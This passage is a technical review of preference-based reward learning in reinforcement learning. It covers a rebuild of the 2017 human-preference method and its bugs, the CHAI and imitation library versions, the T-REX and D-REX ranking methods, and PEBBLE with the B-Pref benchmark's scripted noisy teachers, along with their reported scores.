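After Rahtz finished the basic implementation, training kept failing, and it took a couple of months to find out why. The system trains both the policy and the reward model on the same observations. Rahtz had normalised the observations (rescaled the pixel values to a standard range) for the policy but forgotten to do so for the reward model. The step that normalises the predicted rewards before the agent receives them also had a bug. That step needs a running estimate of how much the rewards vary, which Rahtz describes as tricky to compute.

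Neither fault was obvious, because the reward model predicted preferences well. The clue came from an experiment in which the reward model received the difference between successive frames instead of the frames themselves. The results improved much more than Rahtz could explain. Subtracting one frame from the next removes the large constant values of the background, because anything that stays still becomes zero. This suggested that the pixel values should have been normalised.

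Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher return to the clip that the judge preferred. It can look fine in such a case because it depends only on which return is higher. If a bug divides every reward by 100, returns of 2 and 1 become 0.02 and 0.01, and the accuracy stays the same. But the agent also receives a bonus for acting randomly, and rewards a hundred times too small may not outweigh it. An error in normalising the rewards is even harder to spot, because it occurs after the reward model has made its predictions and cannot affect their accuracy.

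Accuracy also doesn't measure how the reward model spreads a clip's return over its steps. Rewards of 0, 0 and 3 have the same sum as rewards of 3, 0 and 0, so both produce the same result in every comparison. But the agent receives the rewards one step at a time and may learn more easily from one sequence than the other.

### A correct fix that broke training

The other fault involved dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of a neural network during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. The reward model scores the two clips of a pair with two copies of a network that share weights. While tidying up the finished code, Rahtz noticed that dropout was switching off different units in the two copies, so the clips were not being scored in the same way.

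Suppose three units contribute 3, 2 and 1 to a clip's return, and the clip is paired with an exact duplicate. If dropout removes the same unit from both copies, their returns are always equal. If it removes the first unit from one copy and the third from the other, the returns are 3 and 5 (ignoring the rescaling that usually accompanies dropout). The Bradley-Terry model then gives the copy with the lower return a 12% chance of being preferred.

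When Rahtz corrected the mistake by making both copies drop the same units, training stopped working completely, although the reward model's accuracy looked the same as before. The extra noise may have limited the size of the learned rewards, and the fix may have removed that limit without changing which clip scored higher. Whatever the cause, the working version contained an error that no one would have reproduced from reading the paper, and the settings chosen with that error in place did not suit the corrected code.

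### How to check a rebuild

Preference accuracy does not show whether a rebuilt system is faithful to the original. In Rahtz's case, an apparently accurate reward model was not enough to produce a good policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recommends evaluating both the reward model and the policy, and notes that a good policy often does not require a perfectly accurate reward model.

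Training in stages helps to locate faults. The instructions for *rl-teacher* start by training an agent on the ground-truth reward. If this fails, the problem lies in the learning algorithm or the environment, since the reward model is not yet in use. The next stage uses synthetic labels to test the reward model without the uncertainty of human judgement, and the last uses human labels. Rahtz also advises against writing one's own reinforcement learning algorithm for a larger system, because a failure could then come from the algorithm or from the rest of the system. The policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, was the most useful warning sign during a run and showed progress much more clearly than the reward per episode did.

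These checks show whether a rebuild works, which is not the same as whether it matches the original. Rahtz reached all three milestones with a simpler system than the one in the paper:

- The reward model was a single network instead of an ensemble, and the program chose pairs at random instead of by disagreement. Early experiments had suggested that random choice made success more likely.
- The program asked for preferences at a constant rate instead of a falling one.
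- Dropout was the only protection against memorising the labels. The original also used batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, and an adjustable penalty on large weights.
- The loss used the plain Bradley-Terry probability, without the allowance for a judge who answers at random 10% of the time.

Rahtz left out the allowance for random answers because it seemed impossible to implement in a way that would affect the gradients. Using the adjusted probability in the loss does affect them, by shrinking the gradient from a mistaken choice on an obvious pair. The paper explains the adjustment in words, but Rahtz, a careful reader, could not turn them into code. The simpler system's success suggests that Pong and Enduro can be learned without these components, but they may still be necessary in harder games.

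### One success in three runs

Once everything seemed to work, Rahtz set out to write tests that would train an agent from start to finish, but had trouble getting even the dot task to succeed. Rahtz then ran three more copies of a job that had worked before, and only one of the three succeeded.

With a success rate of one in three, a single run is weak evidence of whether the code is right. A faultless rebuild would fail on its first run two times out of three, and would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. The rate itself is also uncertain, because one success in three runs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91%. The dropout result is uncertain for the same reason, since a few failures after the fix could have been bad luck, although Rahtz describes the effect as a complete break.

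The remedy is to do more runs, but this takes a lot of computation. One Pong run with 16 parallel workers used 160 core-hours, so testing a single idea with three seeds took 480 core-hours, or 20 days on one processor core. Rahtz eventually became more productive by running fewer experiments and thinking longer before each one, sometimes for several days.

### The Berkeley version

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, adapted Rahtz's code for its own research. Cody Wild did most of this work in spring 2020, according to the adapted code's documentation. Rahtz's program had fixed options and supported three environments. Wild turned it into a wrapper, a layer of code around an environment that replaces the built-in reward with the predicted one. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on the predicted reward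 without modification, as long as the observations are images. Users can also collect preferences and train on them later, or load a finished reward model.

The Berkeley version includes no new results. It relies on Rahtz's milestones and keeps all his simplifications, so a researcher who uses it as a baseline is testing a single network with randomly chosen pairs rather than the system Christiano and colleagues described. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates its last change to July 2021. The original robot code is also inactive. SourcePulse, which tracks software projects, lists the code's last change as three years old, and the code's instructions still require Python 3.5.

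### The version in the imitation library

CHAI also hosts imitation, the library whose default settings reject episodes of varying length. According to imitation's *Release Notes*, Erik Jenner wrote its first version of the 2017 method, which became part of the library in July 2022. This version is closer to the paper in some respects. By default, it makes fewer queries as training goes on, and users can replace the single network with an ensemble. Since July 2023, they have also been able to choose pairs by the ensemble's disagreement. However, imitation's *Preference Comparisons* page lists synthetic preferences as the only built-in source of labels. Anyone who wants human labels has to add a way to collect them, as the crowdsourcing company Toloka did in *Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*.

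Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) present the *imitation* library partly as a source of reliable baselines. They warn that small implementation details can change results a lot, so a weak baseline can make a new method look better than it is. Automated tests run 98% of the library's code. Gleave and colleagues also trained agents on five simulated robots, with five seeds each, but they tested only four algorithms, all of which learn from an expert's demonstrations or corrections. They published no scores for the 2017 preference method, and the library's *Benchmark Summary*, which uses ten seeds, covers the same four algorithms.

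The scores for one of those four, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), show why this gap matters. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, AIRL scored only 0.09 on the Ant robot in 2022, even though the code had passed its tests. In the later benchmark it scored 0.98. On Half-Cheetah its score fell from 0.99 to 0.63. The developers had tuned the settings and switched to newer versions of the environments in between, so the cause of each change is uncertain. A user who relied on either set of results alone would have badly misjudged AIRL on at least one robot. The preference method has no comparable scores to check.

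The imitation library's Atari tutorial, *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons on Atari*, only demonstrates how to run the code. It uses Asteroids, which was not among the seven Atari games in the 2017 paper, and 15 synthetic comparisons, whereas Christiano and colleagues used thousands. The reward model ends with an accuracy of 47%, slightly worse than guessing. Training is deliberately short, and the tutorial lists some of the larger settings that real training would need.

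Development of the library has nearly stopped. Its first stable version came out in October 2023. The latest release listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of imitation*, version 1.0.1, mainly fixed a bug on machines with more than one graphics processor. Ecosyste.ms counted one change to the code in a year and 95 open issues. People still downloaded the library about 3,900 times a month.

A software consultancy later wrote another Atari version for students, with the reward model and the agent in a single file of fewer than 600 lines. Training pauses while the user labels each batch of clips, so one person can run the whole process without the reward model overfitting to old labels. Labelling and training for the pole-balancing task took less than 30 minutes. In Donkey Kong, the agent got stuck on its way to the first ladder. In Pong, it returned the ball fairly well in the lower half of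 the screen but lost the point whenever the ball was in the upper half. The developers thought more training would probably fix both problems, but did not pursue it because they had written the code for teaching.

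## Ranked demonstrations and extrapolation in T-REX and D-REX

The 2017 system and its rebuilds need someone to give judgements throughout training. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) proposed Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), which needs judgements only once, before training starts. T-REX takes a fixed set of demonstrations (recorded attempts at the task) ranked from worst to best, fits a reward to the ranking, and then trains an agent on that reward. The aim is an agent that does better than the best demonstration, even if all the demonstrations are poor.

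T-REX is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Earlier methods usually find a reward under which the demonstrations are close to optimal, so an agent trained on it tends to copy the demonstrator's faults. A reward of 0 in every state always meets this criterion, because it makes any behaviour optimal. T-REX instead learns a reward that explains why some demonstrations rank above others, and a single strict preference rules out the all-zero reward.

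### Fitting a reward to a dozen recordings

Twelve ranked demonstrations give 66 pairs, which is very little data for a neural network that takes game screens as input. T-REX gets thousands of different pairs by comparing segments of the demonstrations. It draws two demonstrations at random, takes a segment of the same length from each, and labels the segment from the higher-ranked demonstration as better. It trains the network on these labels with the usual pairwise loss. Some labels are wrong because a good demonstration can contain a bad stretch.

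For most Atari games, Brown and colleagues drew 6,000 pairs of segments, each 50 to 100 observations long. The segment from the better demonstration could not start earlier than the other one. This rule avoided pairing the end of a weak game with the opening of a strong one, and it favoured rewards that grow as a game progresses. Short segments did not work in Enduro, so for that game they used 2,000 pairs of whole games with most of the frames removed.

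The reward depends only on the state, so T-REX needs no record of the demonstrator's actions and can learn from video. The agent then trains on this reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that keeps each update small. On the robot tasks, the agent's reward was the average of five networks plus the benchmark's penalty for large torques, so the agent received part of the ground-truth reward. That penalty alone did not make the robots move forward. On Atari, a sigmoid function mapped each predicted reward to a value between 0 and 1, so every step gave the agent a positive reward.

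### When a reward extrapolates

Suppose three demonstrations show a robot running for ten steps at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, and the faster runs rank higher. A reward equal to the speed at each step gives returns of 10, 20 and 30, which match the ranking. It also gives a return of 60 to a ten-step run at 6 metres per second, faster than any demonstration. An agent that maximises this reward will run as fast as it can, whereas one that copies the demonstrations will reach at most 3 metres per second.

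The ranking does not guarantee this result. A reward of 1, 2 and 3 at the three demonstrated speeds and 0 at every other speed fits the ranking just as well, and an agent trained on it would get no reward for going faster than 3 metres per second. Extrapolation requires the network to learn a trend that continues beyond the data. If the robot topples over above 4 metres per second, the demonstrations don't show it. And if the faster runs also leaned further forward, the network may reward leaning instead of speed. The blog post *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Preferences* describes a check that plots predicted returns against true returns to see whether they still agree for trajectories better than the demonstrations. This requires a ground-truth reward, so it works only on benchmarks.

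A follow-up paper gives a condition that guarantees success. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, consider a learned reward that is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. If this reward is never wrong by more than $e$ in any state, the agent beats the demonstrations' average return whenever

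$$J^*-J_D>\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $J^*$ is the best achievable return, $J_D$ is the demonstrations' average return, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference, across features, between the agent's discounted feature total and an optimal policy's. The guarantee therefore requires a demonstrator bad enough to leave room for the learner's errors. If the true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the left side cannot exceed 100. A maximum reward error of 0.01 adds only 2 to the right side, but an error of 0.5 in a single state adds 100, so the guarantee no longer applies. The agent may still succeed, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

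### Results on simulated robots

The demonstrations for the robot tasks came from a PPO agent trained on the ground-truth reward. Brown and colleagues saved its policy at regular intervals during training, recorded 1,000 steps from each version, and ranked the recordings by their true returns. They kept only the worst 9 to 24 recordings for Half-Cheetah, 9 to 18 for Hopper, and 12 or 40 for Ant. Later stages include better demonstrations.

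Brown and colleagues compared T-REX with two imitation methods. Behavioral cloning from observation (BCO) infers the demonstrator's missing actions and copies them. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains an agent until a classifier cannot tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's. The PPO code came from OpenAI Baselines, a public collection of algorithms, but they name no source for their BCO or GAIL code. The table shows the average distance each robot travelled.

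| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX | T-REX, ranked by time | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Half-Cheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Half-Cheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 23.6 | 8.4 |
| Half-Cheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 57.1 | 26.3 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 4.4 | 11.0 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 4.6 | 12.6 |
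| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 26.6 | 5.8 |

T-REX went further than the best demonstration in seven of the eight cases. Agents trained on the ground-truth reward reached 199 on Half-Cheetah, 16 on Hopper and 182 on Ant. T-REX came close to their score on Hopper but stayed far below it on Ant. Half-Cheetah is stronger evidence for T-REX than Hopper, because GAIL also beat the best demonstration at every stage of Hopper without using rankings.

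The column "ranked by time" shows results obtained without a judge. Brown and colleagues ranked the recordings by when the PPO agent had produced them, assuming that it improved as it trained. The results were mostly similar to those with true rankings. They report that agents trained with time-based rankings beat BCO and GAIL everywhere except at the second stage of Ant, but their figures also show GAIL ahead at the third stage of Hopper.

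### Results on Atari games

For each of eight Atari games, T-REX received 12 demonstrations from a partly trained PPO agent. Brown and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, compare videos of these demonstrations in pairs. They collected six answers per pair, took the most common one, and dropped pairs that ended in a tie or "Not Sure". This left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs for each game. "Crowd accuracy" is the share of these remaining pairs on which the workers agreed with the true scores.

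| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowd ranking | Crowd accuracy | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% | −21 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% | 150 | 0 |
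| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% | 88 | 370 |

With true rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games. However, each score is the best of three seeds. If results are normally distributed across seeds, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. A user without a ground-truth reward also could not tell which seed to keep.

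The best demonstration is a more informative standard of comparison here than the imitation methods, BCO and GAIL, which are weak baselines. BCO scored below the average demonstration in every game, and GAIL did so in all but Space Invaders. Tucker, Gleave and Russell had found in 2018 that methods related to GAIL fail on Atari even with near-optimal demonstrations.

In Q\*bert, the agent found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed. The learned reward matched the true score poorly in this game, so the agent's high score is not evidence that T-REX had inferred the goal.

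T-REX does not update its reward during training, and two of its failures resemble earlier ones. In Pong, its reward favoured long games without a clear winner, much as the 2017 agents did when all their labels came from the start of training. In Hero, where Ibarz and colleagues' frozen reward models had also done badly, T-REX scored zero. *SPLASH! Sample-efficient Preference-based inverse reinforcement learning for Long-horizon Adversarial tasks* (2025) suggests that different sections of such a long game are hard to compare. One remedy is to keep updating the reward. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) learn a score from demonstrators of unknown skill and keep refining it with the agent's own behaviour.

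Brown and colleagues trained T-REX on demonstrations by human novices, ranked by true score. It beat the best novice in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not in Ms Pacman or Montezuma's Revenge.

### How many ranking errors T-REX tolerates

Brown and colleagues measured the effect of ranking errors by repeatedly swapping neighbouring demonstrations in the first-stage Hopper ranking. Performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order, or about five of the 36 pairs that nine demonstrations form. These errors are mild because, at least at first, each swap reverses two demonstrations of similar quality.

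The crowd rankings are a harder test. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, but it failed completely in Enduro, where the workers were right on only 59% of pairs. It succeeded in Beam Rider, where they were right on 63%, but a later experiment suggests an explanation other than robustness to errors.

### Rankings made by adding noise

That experiment belongs to the follow-up paper by Brown, Goo and Niekum, whose main contribution is a method that needs no ranking at all. Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX) makes its own ranking in four steps:

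1. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions, which is called behavioral cloning. Unlike T-REX, it therefore needs a record of those actions.
2. It runs the cloned policy at several noise levels. At noise level $\epsilon$, the agent takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and follows the clone otherwise.
3. It ranks the resulting trajectories by noise level, with the least noisy at the top.
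4. It runs T-REX on this ranking.

A single demonstration was enough for each robot task, and ten for each Atari game. From these, D-REX produced 100 ranked trajectories per task.

D-REX assumes that the clone is better than a random policy and gets steadily worse as noise increases. Brown and colleagues support this with a simple model. If the clone picks the best action with probability $\beta$ and there are many actions, the policy at noise level $\epsilon$ makes a mistake with probability $1-\beta(1-\epsilon)$. For $\beta=0.6$, that is 40% without noise, 70% at $\epsilon=0.5$ and 100% at $\epsilon=1$. The model ignores how serious each mistake is, but in experiments on two robots and seven Atari games, the noisy clones' returns also fell almost steadily.

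However, the assumption can fail at low noise levels. In most of the Atari games, a clone without noise often got stuck. In Breakout, for instance, the player has to launch a new ball after losing one, and the clone might never do so. A little noise helps, so D-REX used 0.02 instead of 0 as the lowest noise level on Atari.

D-REX also used some human knowledge on Atari, in the form of four recordings per game in which the player did nothing, which were ranked last. Without these, the learned reward often included a small bonus for staying alive, and some agents waited at the start screen to collect it.

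### A constant reward as a baseline

Many Atari games reward survival, and the sigmoid makes every reward positive. To check whether D-REX had learned more than a bonus for staying alive, Brown and colleagues trained agents with a reward of +1 at every step, on the Atari games only. The scores are again the best of three seeds.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Constant reward | Behavioral cloning | GAIL |
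|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | – | 944 | 2,700 |
| Half-Cheetah | 188 | 973 | – | −116 | 85 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 | 1,269 | 1,778 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 | 83 | 62 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 | 8.6 | −3.4 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 | 1,014 | 738 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 | 530 | 554 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 | 427 | 365 |

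D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. But the constant reward, which contains no information about the task, also beat it in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, so surpassing the demonstrator in those games is weak evidence that a method has learned what the demonstrator wanted. The constant reward also scored higher in Beam Rider than T-REX did with either ranking, which may be why the inaccurate crowd ranking did no harm there. Enduro and Seaquest are better tests because an agent can prolong those games indefinitely by doing nothing. D-REX beat the best demonstration in both games, where the constant reward earned almost no points.

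GAIL's scores also changed between the two papers. It scored 0 in both Q\*bert and Seaquest in the T-REX experiments, but 738 and 554 in the D-REX experiments a few months later. Both sets of experiments used ten demonstrations of roughly similar quality. For D-REX, Brown and colleagues adapted the GAIL code from OpenAI Baselines to read game screens. Differences in implementation are a likely cause, and they matter because GAIL's failure on Atari was part of the original case for T-REX.

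### A counterexample with three actions

Even a perfect optimiser can go wrong if the comparisons are uneven. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) construct a problem with one state, three actions and four demonstrators, in which only action 1 earns any reward. The good demonstrator always takes action 1, and the bad one always takes action 3. The other two both take action 1 with the same small probability $\rho$ and action 2 otherwise.

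The data contain three comparisons, all of them correct: the good demonstrator beats the bad one, and so does each of the two mixed demonstrators. The learned rewards $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ cannot be negative and must add up to 1. With $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, the estimator minimises the Bradley-Terry loss

$$-2\log\sigma\big(\rho r_1+(1-\rho)r_2-r_3\big)-\log\sigma(r_1-r_3).$$

Action 3 loses every comparison, so its reward is 0 and the rewards of the other two actions sum to 1. Two comparisons favour action 2 and one favours action 1. For $\rho=0.05$, the loss is 1.65 if action 1 gets the whole reward, 1.42 if the two share it equally, and 1.35 if action 2 gets it all. The estimator therefore picks action 2, which is worthless, even though one of the demonstrators behaved perfectly.

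Changing one condition at a time, with $\rho$ still at 0.05, shows what each contributes:

| Condition changed | Reward for action 1 | Reward for action 2 | Reward for action 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only one mixed demonstrator | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Each reward can reach 1 independently | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The good demonstrator also beats both mixed ones | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong answer requires all three conditions, but the missing comparison matters most. Adding it gives action 1 the whole reward, even with the duplicate demonstrator and the fixed total. Kim and colleagues present the example as a failure of T-REX and D-REX. But T-REX as published does not fix the total reward, and it draws its pairs from a complete ranking, which would include the missing comparison. The example applies more directly to incomplete data, such as the crowd rankings, which lacked 7 to 12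 of the 66 pairs in each game.

Kim and colleagues' method finds action 1 because it receives more information, namely an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy. This limit is 0 for the good demonstrator. They report that the ranking method did worse in their grid-world experiment than the two methods they plotted, but they give no scores for it. They also say it needs a strict order of the demonstrations, which their experiment does not assume.

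### An application to surgery

Later work has used T-REX as a component. *TROFI* (2025) fits a reward to a ranked subset of trajectories, then uses it to label a whole offline dataset. *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery* (Karimi, Ho, et al., 2024) applied T-REX to a physical robot. The robot had to separate two pieces of tissue at the point where they were attached, using an electrocautery tool (a heated or electrified surgical cutting tool) and only a depth camera's partial view.

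Karimi and colleagues generated poor demonstrations in simulation with a program that moved the tool partly at random. They compared two trajectories only if both started from the same scene. The resulting agents succeeded about 80% of the time in two simulated tasks and did much better than policies cloned from an equal number of expert demonstrations. Agents trained on the ground-truth reward succeeded 85% and almost 90% of the time. Reaching the roughly 80% rate took about 6,500 comparisons in one task and about 800 in the other.

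On real beef muscle, the robot succeeded in five of seven trials without further training. In the other two, it stopped just short of the attachment point, apparently because real tissue looked different from the simulated tissue. The preferences came from a reward that Karimi and colleagues had written by hand, based on the tool's distance from the nearest attachment point, and not from surgeons' rankings. The experiment therefore shows that T-REX can recover a known goal from poor demonstrations and a camera image, but whether it can do so from people's rankings of surgical work remains untested.

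## Scripted teachers and shared code in PEBBLE and B-Pref

T-REX needs judgements only once, but nobody can correct its reward afterwards. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) returned to the online loop of the 2017 system and tried to make it work with fewer labels. Its method lets the agent explore before anyone judges it, trains with an algorithm that reuses old experience, and recomputes the rewards of that experience whenever the reward model changes. Later in 2021, largely the same group at Berkeley released B-Pref, a benchmark whose scripted teachers make errors. Much later work on control tasks builds on PEBBLE and B-Pref together.

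### Exploration before the first label

An untrained policy moves at random, and two clips of a robot twitching on the floor give a judge little to choose between. Ibarz and colleagues had dealt with this by supplying expert demonstrations. PEBBLE instead rewards the agent for novelty during its first 10,000 steps:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t)=\log\lVert s_t-s_t^{k}\rVert,$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest state to $s_t$ among all those in the agent's memory. A state far from anything the agent has visited earns more, so the agent spreads out. By the time the teacher sees the first clips, the robot has tried many ways of moving.

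### Why relabelling saves labels

PEBBLE trains its policy with SAC, an off-policy algorithm that stores every step the agent takes, and its reward, in a *replay buffer* and learns from random samples of it. SAC needs far fewer steps than TRPO, which trained the robots in 2017 and learns only from the current policy's behaviour. But each reward in the buffer comes from whichever reward model was in use at the time. Suppose the same action in the same state is stored twice, with a reward of 0.8 from the old model and 0.2 from the new one. SAC fits its value estimates by least squares, so it would learn from an average reward of 0.5, which neither model predicted. PEBBLE avoids this by recomputing every stored reward with the new model after each refit.

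Relabelling also lets the agent learn more from each answer. With a budget of 1,400 labels on the Walker task, PEBBLE queries the teacher 140 times every 20,000 steps. After the fifth batch of answers, it recomputes the rewards of about 100,000 stored steps, and the agent can learn from all of them immediately. An on-policy learner would have to collect new steps under the new reward, and the teacher would have to keep answering while it did so. Ibarz and colleagues had already recomputed stored rewards in 2018, one batch at a time. In Lee and colleagues' tests on a four-legged robot with 1,400 labels, relabelling improved performance considerably, and the initial exploration improved it further.

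For comparison, the PEBBLE paper rebuilt the 2017 method, later known as PrefPPO, with PPO as its learner, keeping the ensemble and the selection of pairs by disagreement. On three simulated robots, PEBBLE with 1,400 error-free labels performed as well as SAC trained on the ground-truth reward. PrefPPO fell short of PPO trained on the ground-truth reward, even with 2,100 labels. PEBBLE also matched SAC on six robot-arm tasks, but with up to 50,000 labels. Contractors in 2017 needed three to five seconds per answer, so 50,000 labels would take one person between 42 and 69 hours.

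### B-Pref's imperfect teachers

*B-Pref* has four tasks. A two-legged robot (Walker) and a four-legged one (Quadruped) must walk, and a robot arm must press a button (Button Press) or sweep a ball into a hole (Sweep Into). The agent receives measurements such as joint positions instead of images, and the ground-truth reward gives it credit at every step.

The scripted teachers start from a Bradley-Terry probability with two extra parameters:

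$$P[\sigma^i\succ\sigma^j]=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r(s_t^i,a_t^i)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r(s_t^i,a_t^i)\big)+\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r(s_t^j,a_t^j)\big)}.$$

Here $r$ is the ground-truth reward, $H$ is the number of steps in a segment, $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the higher return, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of the early steps. Each imperfect teacher differs from the error-free one, the *oracle*, in a single respect:

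| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $\beta\to\infty$, $\gamma=1$ | Always picks the higher return |
| Random | $\beta=1$ | Draws its answer from the formula |
| Mistaken | $\epsilon=0.1$ | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Short-sighted | $\gamma=0.9$ | Judges mainly by the end of the segment |
| Skipping | $\delta_{\text{skip}}>0$ | Discards the pair if both returns are below a threshold |
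| Indifferent | $\delta_{\text{equal}}>0$ | Declares a tie if the returns differ by less than a threshold |

The short-sighted teacher gives 65% of the total weight to the last ten steps of a 50-step segment. The thresholds rise as the agent improves, because each is a tenth of the current policy's average total reward over the length of a segment. If the policy averages 800 over a 1,000-step episode, it collects an average of 40 in 50 steps, so each threshold is 4.

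The random teacher errs mostly on pairs with similar rewards, whereas the mistaken teacher is wrong 10% of the time even on the most obvious pairs. The random teacher's errors also follow the same model that the learner fits, which makes them easier for the learner to account for. Because $\beta$ is fixed at 1, the random teacher makes fewer errors on tasks with larger rewards.

### Scores and the cost of each error

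B-Pref divides an agent's average return by that of an agent trained on the ground-truth reward, so a score of 1 means that learning from preferences worked as well as learning from the true reward. For the arm tasks it uses success rates. It summarises ten runs by their *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest, so one lucky seed cannot raise the score as it could in the best-of-three results for T-REX. But two of the ten runs can fail completely and also be left out. B-Pref also reports ordinary means, which include such failures.

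B-Pref compared PEBBLE with PrefPPO, giving both the initial exploration, selecting pairs by disagreement and tuning each method's settings for every task. PEBBLE scored higher on most tasks, and its lead was largest on the arm. Both methods generally did well with the oracle, skipping and indifferent teachers but often badly with the random and mistaken ones. Asking more questions early in training, as the 2017 system did, brought no large gain over asking at a constant rate.

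*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports numerical scores for PEBBLE with every teacher except the random one. The table shows the average scores over five runs, as episode returns for the walking robots and success rates for the arm. Hammer, in which the arm drives a screw into a wall, is not one of B-Pref's four tasks.

| Teacher | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
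| Oracle | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Indifferent | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skipping | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| Mistaken, 10% errors | 749 | 292 | 93% | 37% |
| Mistaken, 20% errors | 490 | 171 | 22% | 20% |
| Mistaken, 30% errors | 230 | 125 | 18% | 16% |

The teacher that made mistakes could give up to 500 labels on Walker, 2,000 on Quadruped, 10,000 on Button Press and 20,000 on Hammer, and the other teachers presumably had the same limits. A 10% error rate cut the Quadruped score by more than half but made little difference on Button Press, where the score fell sharply between error rates of 10% and 20%. Ties and skipped pairs did no harm and may have helped, but the oracle's Quadruped and Hammer scores varied so much between runs that five runs are too few to be sure.

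B-Pref also tested a remedy for wrong labels that it attributes to Christiano and colleagues, and found little gain. It replaced the labels 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05. Christiano and colleagues instead adjusted the predicted probability, which has a very different effect. For a wrong answer on a pair whose predicted returns differ by 5, the derivative of the loss is still 0.94 with softened labels, compared with 0.11 under their adjustment. The test is therefore weak evidence about the original remedy.

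### A common base for later methods

Several later methods kept most of PEBBLE and changed one part:

- **SURF** (2022) adds pairs that nobody has judged. If the reward model is at least 99% sure which segment would win, SURF treats that prediction as a label. It also trains on cropped segments of varying length.
- **RUNE** (2022) gives the agent a bonus for reaching states where the reward networks disagree.
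- **QPA** (2023), the method proposed in the paper on query-policy misalignment, asks about the current policy's behaviour instead of drawing on old trajectories.

*PB²* (2025) starts from a setup like QPA's, in which one agent maximises a single learned reward, and adds two agents that share the reward model. A classifier predicts which agent visited a given state, and the added agents earn a bonus for visiting states that identify them, but only while their return is at least 90% of the main agent's. The teacher then compares clips from different agents, which should be easier to tell apart.

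To test this, the experimenters used a teacher that answers at random when two returns are within a set percentage of each other. They describe it as following B-Pref's indifferent teacher, but that teacher declares a tie. Training on a tie pulls the two predicted returns together, while training on a random answer pushes them apart in an arbitrary direction. When the teacher answered at random on pairs with returns within 10% of each other, PB² reached a return of about 750 on Walker, compared with about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. With error-free answers, PB² and QPA performed about equally well.

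A common base makes it easier to find out why one method beats another. Cheng and colleagues ran PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and MRN, a method that adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's value estimates perform, from their public code with mostly the same settings. With the mistaken teacher, averaged over five error rates and ten runs, PEBBLE beat its three successors on all six tasks. On Walker, it scored 692, compared with 584 for RUNE, 537 for MRN and 211 for SURF. Since the methods share so much, the components added to PEBBLE are the likely cause of the lower scores. They were designed to need fewer labels, and they seem to have made the methods more dependent on the labels being right.

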